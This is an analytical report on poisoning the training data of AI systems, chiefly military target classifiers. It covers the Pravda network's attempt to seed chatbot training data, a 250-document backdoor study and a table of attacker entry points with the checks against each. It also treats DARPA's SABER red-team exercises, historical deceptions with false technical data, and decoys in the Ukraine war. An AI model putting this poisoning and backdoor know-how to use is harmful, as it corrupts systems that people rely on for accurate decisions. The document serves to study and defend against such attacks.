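The largest reported attempt to influence AI training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish stories from pro-Russian state media and Telegram channels. It involves no intrusion. The Ukrainian Week reports that the network started in April 2022, now covers 49 countries and published more than three million items in a single year. It also reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has linked 150 sites to the network. John Mark Dougan, an American who moved to Russia and promotes the Kremlin's views, has said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can effectively change global AI".

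NewsGuard's analysts reported in spring 2025 that popular chatbots were repeating the Pravda network's claims. This does not establish poisoning, because a chatbot may have learned a false story in training or may have found it through a web search and summarised it. If the story came from a search, the training data is not at fault, and blocking the site would stop the error at once. A search is more likely to return Pravda's pages when a test asks about an obscure falsehood, since they may be almost the only ones that mention it. Such tests may therefore overstate how much the network affects answers to ordinary questions.

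The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, whose work Ginsberg describes in Breaking Defense, provides better evidence that the material reaches training data. The lab audited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use, and found Pravda content, along with material from the Russian broadcaster RT and a Chinese influence operation called Glassbridge. When prompted, a widely used open-weights model reproduced some of this content almost word for word, which suggests it had trained on the text or on copies of it. The result does not show how often the model would repeat the same claims unprompted, or whether its answers would follow them rather than the many accurate accounts in the same archive.

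Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, using a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicted them. Three million articles about a well-covered war have to compete with everyone else's articles about it, which makes them less overwhelming than a comparison with the 250 documents suggests.

Pravda's operators publish false material and rely on AI companies to collect it, so their method is closer to setting up decoys than to breaking into a database. Each archived page is an accurate copy of what the site published.

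### What each entry point requires

A military dataset is harder to reach than the open web, but it depends on many outside suppliers. The table lists what an opponent would need at each point to hide launchers from a classifier, and which check is most likely to catch the attempt.

| Entry point | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public imagery | A website, or money for lapsed domains | Which public collections developers use | Comparing files with their original hashes |
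| Pretrained model | An altered copy that the victim will download | Which model the victim will choose | The publisher's signature; inspection of the parameters |
| Labelling contractor | A job or a stolen login | The labelling rules | A second, independent labeller |
| Simulation vendor | Influence over the 3D models or software | Which vehicle features the vendor represents | Independent measurements of the real vehicle |
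| Insider | Existing permission to change data | Often already has it | A log that no single person can rewrite |
| Classified store | An intrusion or a recruited employee | The network and how the data is organised | Signed files and offline copies |
| Staged scene | Control of the ground under the sensor | When and how the other side is watching | Other sensors and sources |

Attackers at the top of the table need little access but have little control over the result. A website owner who posts a false picture cannot choose which military model, if any, will learn from it. A labelling contractor's employee handles the actual training images but may see only a small batch, and may not know which model it will train. The employee could still do serious damage if that batch contained most of the examples of a rare launcher.

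An insider can combine access with knowledge of the tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives the example of an attacker who gets into the data store used for retraining and makes the model perform worse in one environment while "still performing well on test ranges". Planning this would require knowing roughly where the developers test.

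An insider can also poison a training set by removing accurate data. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, includes biased sampling, which removes rare but critical signatures from the training data. If an insider deleted half the pictures of a new launcher, every remaining image and label would still be correct. The entry concerns systems that monitor telemetry and radio signals for signs of an intruder, and it describes a technique rather than an incident.

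Isolating a classified data store from outside networks stops many remote attacks but does little against poisoned data that arrives in approved material. If developers copy a public dataset or a pretrained model into the store, they copy its faults too, and the store's security then protects the false data from later changes along with the true data.

### Provenance records and signed data

The NSA and its partners base much of their advice on provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. They recommend an append-only ledger, a log that people can add entries to but not remove them from, so that nobody acting alone can change the dataset undetected. Each file also gets a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, so changing even a single pixel changes the code. The original owner signs the data digitally, and anyone who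 revises it signs the revision.

These measures cover most cyber-injected poisoning after the data arrives. If an intruder relabels 300 launchers as fuel trucks, the hashes of the label files will no longer match, the ledger will have no authorised change to explain the difference, and the developers can restore the earlier version. The agencies advise checking the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, abandoning the run for a full audit. A ledger that lists the whole dataset would also reveal which pictures are missing from a biased sample.

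Tampering by an authorised person is harder to catch. If a contractor signs a false label when first creating it, the signature is valid and the hash matches. Once someone discovers the error, developers can still use the record to find everything else the contractor labelled, then delete it and retrain. In earlier experiments, this was the most reliable repair.

Provenance helps much less with staged scenes, because a photo of a plywood launcher is still a genuine file. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit for content credentials, which are secure records attached to media files. On their own, these records cannot establish "whether a piece of content is 'true'". Provenance could still show that most pictures of a launcher came from one parade ground or one defector, which would be a good reason to look for pictures from other sources.

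The agencies also tell organisations that buy data or models to ask suppliers for a certificate that their products contain no known compromised data. This would nominally cover the simulation vendor and the pretrained model. But a supplier can only certify what it knows, so a vendor that unknowingly took a launcher's length from a forged manual would sign in good faith.

Two other pieces of advice are better suited to civilian systems than to a military classifier at the start of a war. The guidance suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned samples, provided there are few of them. This should dilute ordinary false examples, but it can also strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found. The agencies also suggest treating slow changes in performance as a sign of ordinary drift and abrupt ones as a sign of an attack. But the outbreak of a war can cause an abrupt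 drop without tampering, and an opponent could stage decoys over several years without causing a sudden change.

That makes trusted test data more important. The agencies want developers to keep training and evaluation data separate, and to repeat their verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. For an enemy's launchers, independently verified test images might show vehicles that an ally has captured or bought, or sites where a launch confirmed that a launcher was present. Even a small holdout set could reveal ordinary errors, wherever they were introduced, but it would not reveal a backdoor unless its images included the trigger.

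### DARPA's SABER tests

SABER is meant to test how much of the laboratory evidence holds for fielded equipment. It funds a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack real military AI systems during exercises. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, listed eight ways such a team could interfere (Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). Two of them poison the training data, one by manipulating the environment and the other by entering the database. The remaining six are manipulating sensors, corrupting the feed from sensor to database, altering the model directly, degrading its live input, probing the model for information, and placing a trigger or deceptive patch in the field. The list has no separate entry for labelling contractors or simulation companies.

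The plan covers 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each exercise has four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model, so it has much less access than the attacker in most published experiments. DARPA expects the published results to be an upper limit on what attacks achieve in practice. That may not hold for staged scenes, which few of those experiments tested.

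SABER scores the red team with a formula that combines damage, time and cost:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. If the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and the attack halves the vehicle's average speed, then P is also 0.5 and R is 2. If a better attack cuts the speed to a quarter of normal, R rises to 2.4. This 20 percent improvement is the target for the third experiment. The team would get the same score by leaving the damage unchanged and halving the time, so a rising R does not by itself mean that the systems are more vulnerable than previously thought.

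Poisoning is only part of DARPA's SABER programme. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA responded to a prospective bidder who asked whether the defending team would definitely retrain on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA answered that there were no guarantees but that "we will test poisoned data pipelines". The exercises will also compare attackers with different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. That comparison would help to settle how much of an advantage an intruder has over an army that can only arrange what the sensors see.

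Even so, a nine-month exercise cannot reproduce years of peacetime deception. It also measures success by a vehicle's speed and a drone's completed missions, not by the share of launchers a classifier finds. SABER assesses vulnerabilities and does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders. Much of the work is secret, and researchers need DARPA's approval before publishing any of it.

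### Why the absence of public cases proves little

A poisoning becomes public only if the victim notices it and someone then discloses it. Both are doubtful for a military classifier. Dave Banerjee, who writes on AI security, notes that poisoned examples can leave no obvious traces in the finished model, and a force may blame the model's errors on camouflage or bad weather. A company such as Hugging Face has customers to inform after a breach, but a defence ministry that found false data would have good reasons to stay silent. For example, it could mislead the opponent into thinking the poisoning was still working. The attacker would also want secrecy, and the Lieber Institute has published a proposal for the United States to use poisoning covertly.

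How much an absence of known cases should lower an analyst's estimate of military poisonings depends on how often victims notice them and how often the noticed cases become public. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that there have been no poisonings or ten. If victims notice one in five and one in ten of those becomes public, each poisoning has a 2 percent chance of becoming known, and the chance that all ten stay hidden is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent. Hearing of no cases should then lower the analyst's probability that there have been ten only from 50 to 45 percent. If victims noticed four in five and half of those became public, hearing of no cases should lower it to below 1 percent. Nobody outside the governments concerned has good figures for either rate.

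A lack of reported cases also cannot raise the estimated probability that poisoning has happened, however well attackers may hide it. Reports are at least as likely to be absent if no poisoning has happened as if it has. An argument that military poisoning has already occurred would need other evidence, such as a recovered plan, a defector's account or a dataset with unexplained changes.

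## Historical cases of rivals learning from false technical data

Intelligence services fed false technical data to their rivals long before anyone trained a classifier, and governments have since released records of several such operations. These cases show what kinds of false data capable opponents accepted and whether contrary evidence led them to correct their mistakes. Because the data went to gunners, engineers and intelligence officers, the cases cannot show how much accuracy a model would lose.

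### Reporting where the flying bombs fell

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London from northern France. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that flew on a preset compass heading. According to Plane Historia, a popular history site, a propeller-driven counter measured the distance flown and determined when the bomb had reached the target area. To correct the distance setting for later bombs, crews had to learn where earlier ones had landed.

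The Germans had little chance to check the false information themselves. Brader (1991), in *Missiles*, summarises the memoir of R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff. Jones wrote that Britain had kept German reconnaissance aircraft away from London since mid-1941. The Germans therefore relied on agents in Britain, whom British intelligence controlled. According to HistoryNet, decoded German messages and other inside sources had convinced the British by July 1942 that no real German agents were left in the country. Howard, in *Strategic deception in the Second World War*, a volume of the British official history, writes that decoded radio traffic also showed the Allies how much of the false information the Germans believed.

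The fullest insider account of the V-1 deception is *The Double-Cross System*, by J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised the double agents. German handlers soon asked the agents for detailed reports on the bombs. *Doodlebug Summer* (telescoper, 2014) recounts that Garbo, a Spaniard whom the handlers trusted highly, received his request in mid-June. The agents could not simply invent answers. If a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral and an agent reported that it had landed in Islington, the truth would soon reach Germany and expose the agent. London's evening papers later increased this risk by printing maps of where bombs had fallen in some boroughs.

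British officers noticed that most of the bombs were landing two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. They planned to have the agents exaggerate the number falling to the north and west of London and, where possible, keep quiet about those in the south and east. The Germans would then believe that they were overshooting and shorten the range.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every report is true. Suppose that bombs land on average 2.5 miles short of the centre and scatter along the line of flight with a standard deviation of 5 miles. About 31 percent then fly past the centre. If the agents report all of those but only a quarter of the bombs that fall short, the average reported bomb lands about 0.2 miles beyond the centre, and the Germans see no reason to correct their aim. If the agents report only the bombs that flew past, the average is 3.2 miles too far. An insider who deletes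 rare signatures from a training set biases the sample in the same way, although the British did so without altering any German files.

The Chiefs of Staff argued for the plan, saying that the bombs had to fall somewhere and should fall where fewer people lived. The Cabinet rejected it because it thought it "a serious matter to assume any direct degree of responsibility" for which areas the bombs hit. The Chiefs of Staff tried again, and in mid-August the officers obtained a grudging directive that let them keep confirming the enemy's belief that he had "no need to lengthen his range" and, within limits, strengthen that belief.

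### Evidence that could have exposed the error

The British worried that the Germans had their own way of locating the bombs, and they did. According to Plane Historia, some V-1s carried a radio transmitter that switched on over the Channel and sent a Morse code identifying the launch site, so German stations could follow the signal. By a widely repeated account, these signals showed that the bombs were falling short. Colonel Max Wachtel, whose regiment launched them, is supposed to have compared the signals with the agents' reports and concluded that the transmitters were faulty, because superiors had assured him that the agents were reliable.

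If that account is right, Wachtel received correct live data, but it made no difference because he judged it by whether it agreed with the false data. The recovery formula for the launcher example assumed that a force would give each new example at least as much weight as an old one, but Wachtel gave the transmitters no weight. Treating every report equally would hardly have helped him. If one report in ten came from a transmitter and showed a bomb 2.5 miles short, while the other nine averaged 0.2 miles too far, the average would be less than a tenth of a mile short. Wachtel had some reason to doubt the transmitters, since radio bearings had errors of their own, but with a few trustworthy measurements he could have checked both the agents and the transmitters.

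German aircraft photographed London again in mid-1944. Brader writes that cloud covered part of the city and that the Germans could not tell which damage was recent.

The Germans also believed the reports of a source called Ostro, whom the British did not control, although nearly everything in them was false. British officers plotted Ostro's reports on a map and worked out the average point of impact they implied. They then gave their own double agents reports that would bring the overall average to the place they wanted. This required knowing what else the Germans were receiving, and an army staging decoys for a satellite seldom knows that about its rival.

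### How far the German aim moved

The bombs were falling short before the Germans could have acted on any false report. In the first sustained attack, on 15 and 16 June, 73 bombs reached Greater London and more than two-thirds of them fell south of the Thames, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter in the British official history of air defence. The deception could therefore only discourage the Germans from correcting the error or persuade them to make it larger.

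Historians disagree about how much the deception achieved. One common estimate is that the double agents reduced the number of V-1s that struck the London region by a quarter, while other accounts find little evidence that the Germans changed their aim. The effect is hard to establish partly because, if the Germans were persuaded not to correct their aim, there would be no order in the archives to show it. Guns, fighters and balloons also brought down many bombs on the way to London, so the pattern of impacts did not depend on the range setting alone. The officers also received the directive only weeks before the main launches from France ended in about September.

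The evidence is somewhat better for the V-2, a ballistic rocket that Germany began firing at London in September 1944. The Germans could calculate exactly when each rocket would arrive, so they could match an agent's report to a particular launch. The British gave the agents real locations of hits in central London, but paired them with the times at which other rockets had landed five to eight miles short. A German officer who looked up the launch for that time would find the settings that had sent a rocket short and conclude that they had hit the centre. In machine-learning terms, the inputs were genuine and the labels were wrong. (Jones, in Brader's summary, says that the British invented this trick for the V-1. Masterman doubts that the Germans could match times to individual flying bombs.)

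Over the four weeks from 20 January 1945, the rockets' average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside the London region. A captured German map, based on a fortnight of agents' reports, put the average near Charing Cross, in central London. Together, the shift and the map are good evidence that the Germans were wrong about where the rockets were landing while their aim got worse. However, Masterman infers the connection between the two from the results and cites no German order to shorten the range.

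HistoryNet goes further, saying the false reports tricked the Germans into firing most of their V-2s short of central London. But the rocket was inaccurate anyway. By Jones's figures, only about three in eight of those aimed at London reached even the wider region.

Masterman also credits the deception with saving "many thousands of lives". This claim rests on a scientific expert's estimate of how many more people would have died if the average impact had been five miles further west each week. The expert knew nothing of the double agents and assumed that the Germans had miscalculated. The estimate therefore covers the lives saved by the German error, but it does not show how much of that error the agents caused.

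### False research for Soviet collectors

During the Cold War, American agencies passed false data to Soviet intelligence officers who were looking for weapons research. In Operation Shocker, which began in 1959 and lasted 23 years, the FBI had a US Army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, pose as a spy for Soviet military intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved what he handed over, which included more than 4,000 documents about a new nerve gas that the United States believed nobody could weaponize. According to Wikipedia's *Operation Shocker*, the purpose was to make Soviet scientists waste resources duplicating the work.

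Keeping such a channel open for decades took constant care. David Wise, who wrote a book about the case, said in a C-SPAN interview that the FBI was alarmed when it could find no trace of a woman Cassidy was courting. It suspected that Soviet intelligence had sent her, until it learned that she had spent 20 years in a convent under another name.

The operation may have taught Soviet chemists something useful. Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) implies that the false documents helped prompt the programme that produced Novichok, a family of exceptionally potent nerve agents. Penguin Random House's description of the book says only that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create such a gas. Neither establishes a causal link, and Soviet chemists had their own reasons to look for stronger agents. But the effect is possible because documents that present a failed line of research as a success still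 reveal what the other side has been investigating, and a persistent rival may succeed where the originator failed.

The FBI ran a similar operation through another double agent, Dmitri Polyakov, who falsely reported that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. Anyone in Moscow who believed this had a reason to expand the Soviet programme. Both operations illustrate the risk that a rival will respond to false data in ways the deceiver did not intend.

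The Farewell affair shows more clearly how a deceiver can use knowledge of what the other side lacks. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB directorate that collected foreign technology, and code-named him Farewell. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that the CIA supplied a pen with which Vetrov could secretly photograph documents. He delivered about 4,000 documents, including a list of the technology that the KGB still wanted.

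In January 1982, Gus Weiss, an official on the US National Security Council staff, proposed that the CIA supply items on the Soviet list of wanted technology in versions that would look genuine on arrival but fail later. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence.

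The misleading information Weiss describes is the closest parallel to poisoning a training set. A faulty chip is eventually noticed when it fails, but false data about how a stealth aircraft appears on radar could stay in a recognition library until the aircraft arrived. Weiss does not say what the information contained or whether anyone used it this way.

Weiss also argued that the operation would help even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would begin to doubt everything they had collected, including the genuine material. This was a serious threat, because the KGB had been meeting two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection requirements and much Soviet research depended on the results. A force that discovers poison in its training data has the same problem, because discarding the whole dataset also removes the good examples.

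Suspicion harmed the French side of the affair. In 1985, after details of the case surfaced in France, President François Mitterrand came to believe, mistakenly according to Weiss, that Vetrov had been a CIA plant, and dismissed the head of the service that had handled him.

Weiss reports that the programme was a "great success" and that the Soviets never detected it. He had proposed it himself and cites no Soviet assessment of the damage, so his account is good evidence of what the Americans did but weaker evidence of its effects. The best-known and most doubtful claim is that the sabotage caused a huge explosion in Siberia, supposedly on a gas pipeline. A column in the Taipei Times (2004) makes this claim, but the explosion is disputed. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a pipeline but no explosion.

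### A plan to fake a missile interception

In 1983 and 1984 the US Army ran four tests of an interceptor designed to destroy a ballistic missile's warhead by colliding with it. The Defense Department planned to deceive the Soviet Union by using equipment on the target that would make a near miss look like a hit. It wanted American missile defence to seem more advanced than it was, in order to influence arms-control talks.

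The Defense Department planned to fake a hit in its missile interceptor tests but never did so. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and that the department dropped it before the third. The interceptor hit its target in the fourth test, in June 1984.

GAO examined data from the fourth test and concluded that the interceptor had guided itself with its own infrared sensor and that the collision had destroyed the target. Before GAO's review, many people believed that the Army had rigged the test, a claim by anonymous former officials that American newspapers carried in 1993. One of them, a Pentagon scientist whom The Independent quoted, said that a radio beacon on the target had guided the interceptor. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,'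 Paper Says* reports the sources' claim that the Army had rigged the test partly to secure money from Congress. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* notes that officials familiar with the tests denied the rigging. GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier to see in infrared, and had told Congress neither about that nor about the deception plan.

The case is evidence only of intent, because a government was ready to stage a weapons test for the other side's sensors but no Soviet analyst received a false result from it. It also shows that a staged result is hard to confine to the opponent. If the Army had faked a hit, Congress would have relied on it when voting money for missile defence, and American engineers who didn't know about the deception might have used the test data in their own models.

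### Signals held back for war

A force can also weaken an opponent's classifier by withholding true examples. Every radar has measurable characteristics, such as its frequencies, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. Armed forces monitor one another's radars for years and store these characteristics, called signatures, in libraries. An aircraft's warning receiver compares each signal it picks up with the signatures in its library and uses the closest match to show the crew which radar is tracking them.

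War reserve modes are settings that a force builds into its equipment but avoids using in peacetime where anyone might record them. When a radar switches to such a mode in war, the opponent's signal library has no entry for it. The opponent's receiver may then report an unknown signal, which at least warns the crew that something is there. A classifier that can only output known radars will misidentify the signal, perhaps with high confidence.

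Holding a mode in reserve for war can do as much damage as poisoning every example. Suppose that all the launchers in the earlier worked example's training set are genuine, with signatures averaging 2, so the threshold is correctly set at 1. In war the launchers switch to a mode that averages 0.5. The classifier then detects Φ(0.5 − 1), or 31 percent, of them, the same share as when every training example was a decoy. The shares match because detection depends on the gap between the average signature and the threshold, and the reserve mode lowers the signature by 1.5, the same amount by which the decoys raised the threshold.

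The repair differs, however, because withholding signals creates a distribution shift without adding false data that the force could delete. The force instead needs recordings of the new mode and a way to link them to the right radar, such as a photograph of the transmitting site. With both, it can update its library, and the mode loses much of its value. The owner therefore benefits most in the first days and has a reason to save the mode for an important battle. It is hard to judge from public sources how well this works, because a reserve mode is useful only while its details are secret.

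Missile defence had a similar gap in its data. A panel of the US Army Science Board concluded that it could not say with confidence whether American sensors could distinguish Soviet warheads from the decoys around them in mid-flight. One reason was that the Soviets had not tested the relevant decoys and other aids where the United States could observe them. The United States could not tell from the missing data whether the Soviets were hiding such equipment or did not have it.

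### Armed forces that falsify their own records

A military can corrupt its own training data without an opponent's help. Officers whose careers depend on good results have a reason to script exercises, leave out failures and tell their superiors what they want to hear. A model later trained on the resulting records learns from a falsified version of events.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argues that China's military relies on simulations and war games because it has not fought a major war since 1979. The paper also argues that subordinates filter intelligence to match what the leadership expects, and that planning models trained on such reports could make China too confident about a war over Taiwan. It compares this risk with Russia's miscalculations in Ukraine.

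The argument is plausible, but the evidence supports only its first steps. China's own military press has criticised units for rehearsing exercises in advance and performing them for inspectors. This is good evidence that the practice exists, but a poor guide to how common it is. The case for Russia is inferred from its army's performance in February 2022, which was so much worse than its leaders expected that the army had probably been sending them flattering reports. However, bad planning and the secrecy around the invasion could explain much of the failure. The institute doesn't identify any falsified exercise records or any Chinese model trained on them, and its claims about AI are predictions of what such records would do.

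A small calculation shows how the error would spread. Suppose that half of all practice missiles hit their targets, but units leave three out of every four misses out of their reports. The records then show a hit rate of 80 percent. A planning model that wants at least a 95 percent chance of destroying a target looks for the smallest number of missiles n that satisfies

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

where h is the hit rate. With h = 0.8, the model assigns two missiles. At the true rate of 0.5 it should assign five, and the two it does assign have only a 75 percent chance of success. Testing the model on other exercise reports would not expose the mistake, because those reports leave out misses too.

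If every unit exaggerated equally, a few honestly reported trials would be enough to correct the hit rate. Uneven exaggeration is harder to correct because the model would rank the units with the most ambitious commanders above the most capable ones, and no single adjustment could fix that ranking.

A target classifier trained on a staged exercise would learn different mistakes. The "enemy" vehicles would arrive at the announced time and place, probably in good weather, and the labels might come from the script even when the sensor had not shown the vehicle clearly. The model could learn to recognise the exercise ground instead of the vehicles. If operators reported finding every vehicle, the sensor would also look better than it was, because they already knew where to look.

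No opponent is known to have deliberately encouraged a military to falsify its own records. The institute does recommend that the United States and its allies put false indicators into open sources and computer networks from which Chinese models learn. That would add false data from outside, and the institute does not report that anyone has done it. A rival could in principle reinforce a military's self-deception by behaving as its flattering reports predict, for example by withdrawing ships so that a patrol appears to have driven them away. Proving this would take evidence of intent, because ships withdraw for many other reasons.

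### Why recipients accepted false data

The successful deceptions used a channel that the recipient already trusted, and the people responsible for that channel often had reasons to defend it. Masterman traced nearly every serious German blunder to handlers who were making money from an agent, gaining prestige from one or protecting a comfortable post in a neutral country. In December 1944, the same month that Britain decorated Garbo, the German office in Madrid pleaded with Berlin to confirm an Iron Cross for him, citing his "complete, and express confidence in the Fuehrer". An office so committed to an agent was badly placed to judge whether his reports about rockets were true. The same conflict of interest could arise in a modern programme if the team that bought or collected a dataset also had to certify it.

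Deceivers earned most of their rivals' trust by passing them true information. In 1945 the Admiralty wanted to keep German submarines out of waters that it did not have enough mines to protect. A double agent called Tate told the Germans about new minefields, which he claimed to have learned of from a friend on a minelaying ship. To build up the friend's reputation, the British let Tate report real submarine losses, which had other causes, before the Germans knew the details. News of surviving prisoners, some of it from the Red Cross, later confirmed the losses.

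Then, by chance, a submarine reported that a mine had damaged it so badly that its crew had to sink it. It gave no exact position, but it was in the general area of Tate's imaginary minefields. The Germans took this as proof that the minefields existed and closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines. They had checked the agent's story against seemingly independent evidence, but it was too vague to show whether the mine belonged to the minefields he had described. A sensor that detects heat but not shape could confirm a decoy launcher in the same way.

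Sometimes the recipient had a better check available and failed to use it. From 1941 until the end of the war, double agents misled Germany about the nets that protected British merchant ships from torpedoes. The nets caught a torpedo by its tail, and a fairly simple countermeasure might have defeated them. Ships fitted with the nets regularly called at neutral ports where German agents were active, yet Masterman reports that Germany never learned how the nets worked.

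Masterman also thought that the timing helped, because spies are hard to catch in peacetime, but wartime suspicion, identity checks and control of communications make spying in an enemy country nearly hopeless. If he was right, a defender is more likely to control all of an opponent's human sources after fighting starts, which is when the opponent most needs fresh data to correct its peacetime errors. Operation Shocker and the Farewell affair show that deception can also last for years in peacetime, though neither gave the United States control of everything the Soviets collected.

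These cases are not a fair sample of attempts to deceive a rival with technical data, and successes are probably overrepresented among the known cases. Much of what is known comes from people on the side that succeeded, such as Masterman, who supervised the double agents, and Weiss, who proposed the Farewell operation. People seldom write books about deceptions that the target quickly saw through, and deceptions that still work stay secret.

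Deceptions that the United States and Britain may have suffered are also less well documented. *Disinformation*, an article that the CIA kept in its files and later released, describes an argument over whether one unit should combine reports from agents, surveillance cameras and intercepted signals, so that false data in one source would be easier to spot. Opponents in the American agencies doubted that the Soviets had ever carried out a massive deception of US monitoring systems. Masterman, by contrast, believed that the Germans were at least Britain's equals in espionage and asked whether they had been "equally successful in turning our weapon against us".

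## What recent wars show about decoys and retraining speed

Ukraine trains recognition models on footage from the war it is fighting, so its experience gives some idea of how quickly a force can correct a classifier with live data. Russia and Ukraine use decoys and altered vehicles to mislead each other's drones and missiles, but no public evidence shows that these have put false examples into a training set.

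### How Ukraine gathers and labels footage

Ukraine's war with Russia shows how soon training data can go out of date. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes how volunteers first labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to track Russian columns. After Russian troops left northern Ukraine, their vehicles seldom passed such cameras, and the models became much less useful. The volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, turned to drone footage, in which vehicles vary far more in size, angle and sharpness. Ukraine's record cannot show how a model trained on years of staged peacetime images would perform in the first week of a war, because no available product could classify Russian equipment in drone footage when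 Russia invaded in February 2022.

Most of the footage now comes from Delta, a military system that gathers video and reports and plots enemy positions on a shared map. The ministry had too few people to label all the footage, so volunteers and private companies helped. The Avengers team gave them common rules on matters such as image resolution and season. Such rules make labels consistent but do not expose decoys.

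In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that it had millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. By August it put the number at 5 million, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. A detection system trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not explain how it counted the targets, but any such count leaves out vehicles hidden well enough to escape both the software and the analysts.

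Even a collection this large could mislead a model about a rare vehicle. Suppose 10,000 of the frames show a particular missile launcher. If ten drones each filmed a decoy for two minutes and annotators labelled one frame per second as a launcher, those 1,200 decoy frames would make up 11 percent of the launcher examples.

Ukraine now lets approved defence companies train their own models on this data. Applicants must have no Russian owners or managers, no business in Russia or occupied territory, and no sanctions against them. Approved companies train on the ministry's platform without direct access to its databases, which should make it hard for a dishonest developer to change the labels. These safeguards do not help with decoys that Ukrainian annotators have already mislabelled.

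Any such mistakes could also reach allied models. Britain is due to become the first foreign partner with access to the data, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*) that Britain might use the data to identify targets. Britain would then be training a model in peacetime on footage from this war, with few ways to check what a Ukrainian drone had actually filmed years earlier.

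Other developers use data that is easier to tamper with. CSIS reports that companies also collect their own combat footage or take it from social media. ZIR, a Ukrainian company whose software locks on to vehicles from a kilometre away, trained its model on open-source data. An opponent could try to poison a model like this by posting staged videos, without getting into a database or placing a decoy in view of a Ukrainian drone.

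### What decoys and paint have fooled

The table separates the possible results of each deception. Only the last column would be poisoning.

| Practice | Fooled people? | Fooled a fielded model? | Became a false training example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable tanks and dummy guns | Yes, at times | Yes, at times | Possible, not shown |
| Tyres on bombers | No sign of it | Plausible, not shown for any weapon | No sign of it |
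| Painted outlines of aircraft and submarines | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Striped trucks | No sign of it | Disputed | Not shown |
| Recorded soldiers' voices | Intended, not shown | No sign of it | Not shown |

The entries for inflatable tanks and dummy guns are based on a CSIS study, which reports that both sides use them often and that they confuse both drone operators and recognition software. CSIS also reports that AI can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Both findings may be true for different decoys and software, but CSIS gives no error rates, and some of its interviewees sell the software. Inflatable decoys are the most likely way for poisoning to occur in this war, because annotators may accept a drone operator's mistaken report.

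Russia began laying old tyres on the wings and bodies of its bombers in about August 2023, according to Newdick (2026) in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. The likely purpose was to confuse missiles that compare their camera view with a stored image of the target. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Newdick treats this as confirmation of Russia's motive, but Moore was giving a general example and did not mention any missile that had missed a bomber because of tyres.

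The tyres are a form of evasion. "Bomber" is still the correct label for a photograph of a tyre-covered bomber, and the picture could help a later model recognise bombers covered in tyres. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases, and RFE/RL describes these outlines as lures for missiles. Unlike the tyres, they show targets that aren't there, so they would poison a dataset if analysts labelled them as real, but they are publicly known.

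Some deception is still aimed at soldiers. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices, and then uncrewed vehicles and drones took a Russian trench. The attack's success does not show how many defenders believed the recordings.

The clearest attempt to defeat recognition models in use on the battlefield came in mid-2026. Ukraine had started using drones with AI guidance, including the American-made Hornet, to hunt supply trucks far behind the front. Photographs then showed Russian trucks with white stripes painted over their usual dark green, and others with a swirling pattern. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint pushed the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no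 longer looked like the images the classifier had been trained on.

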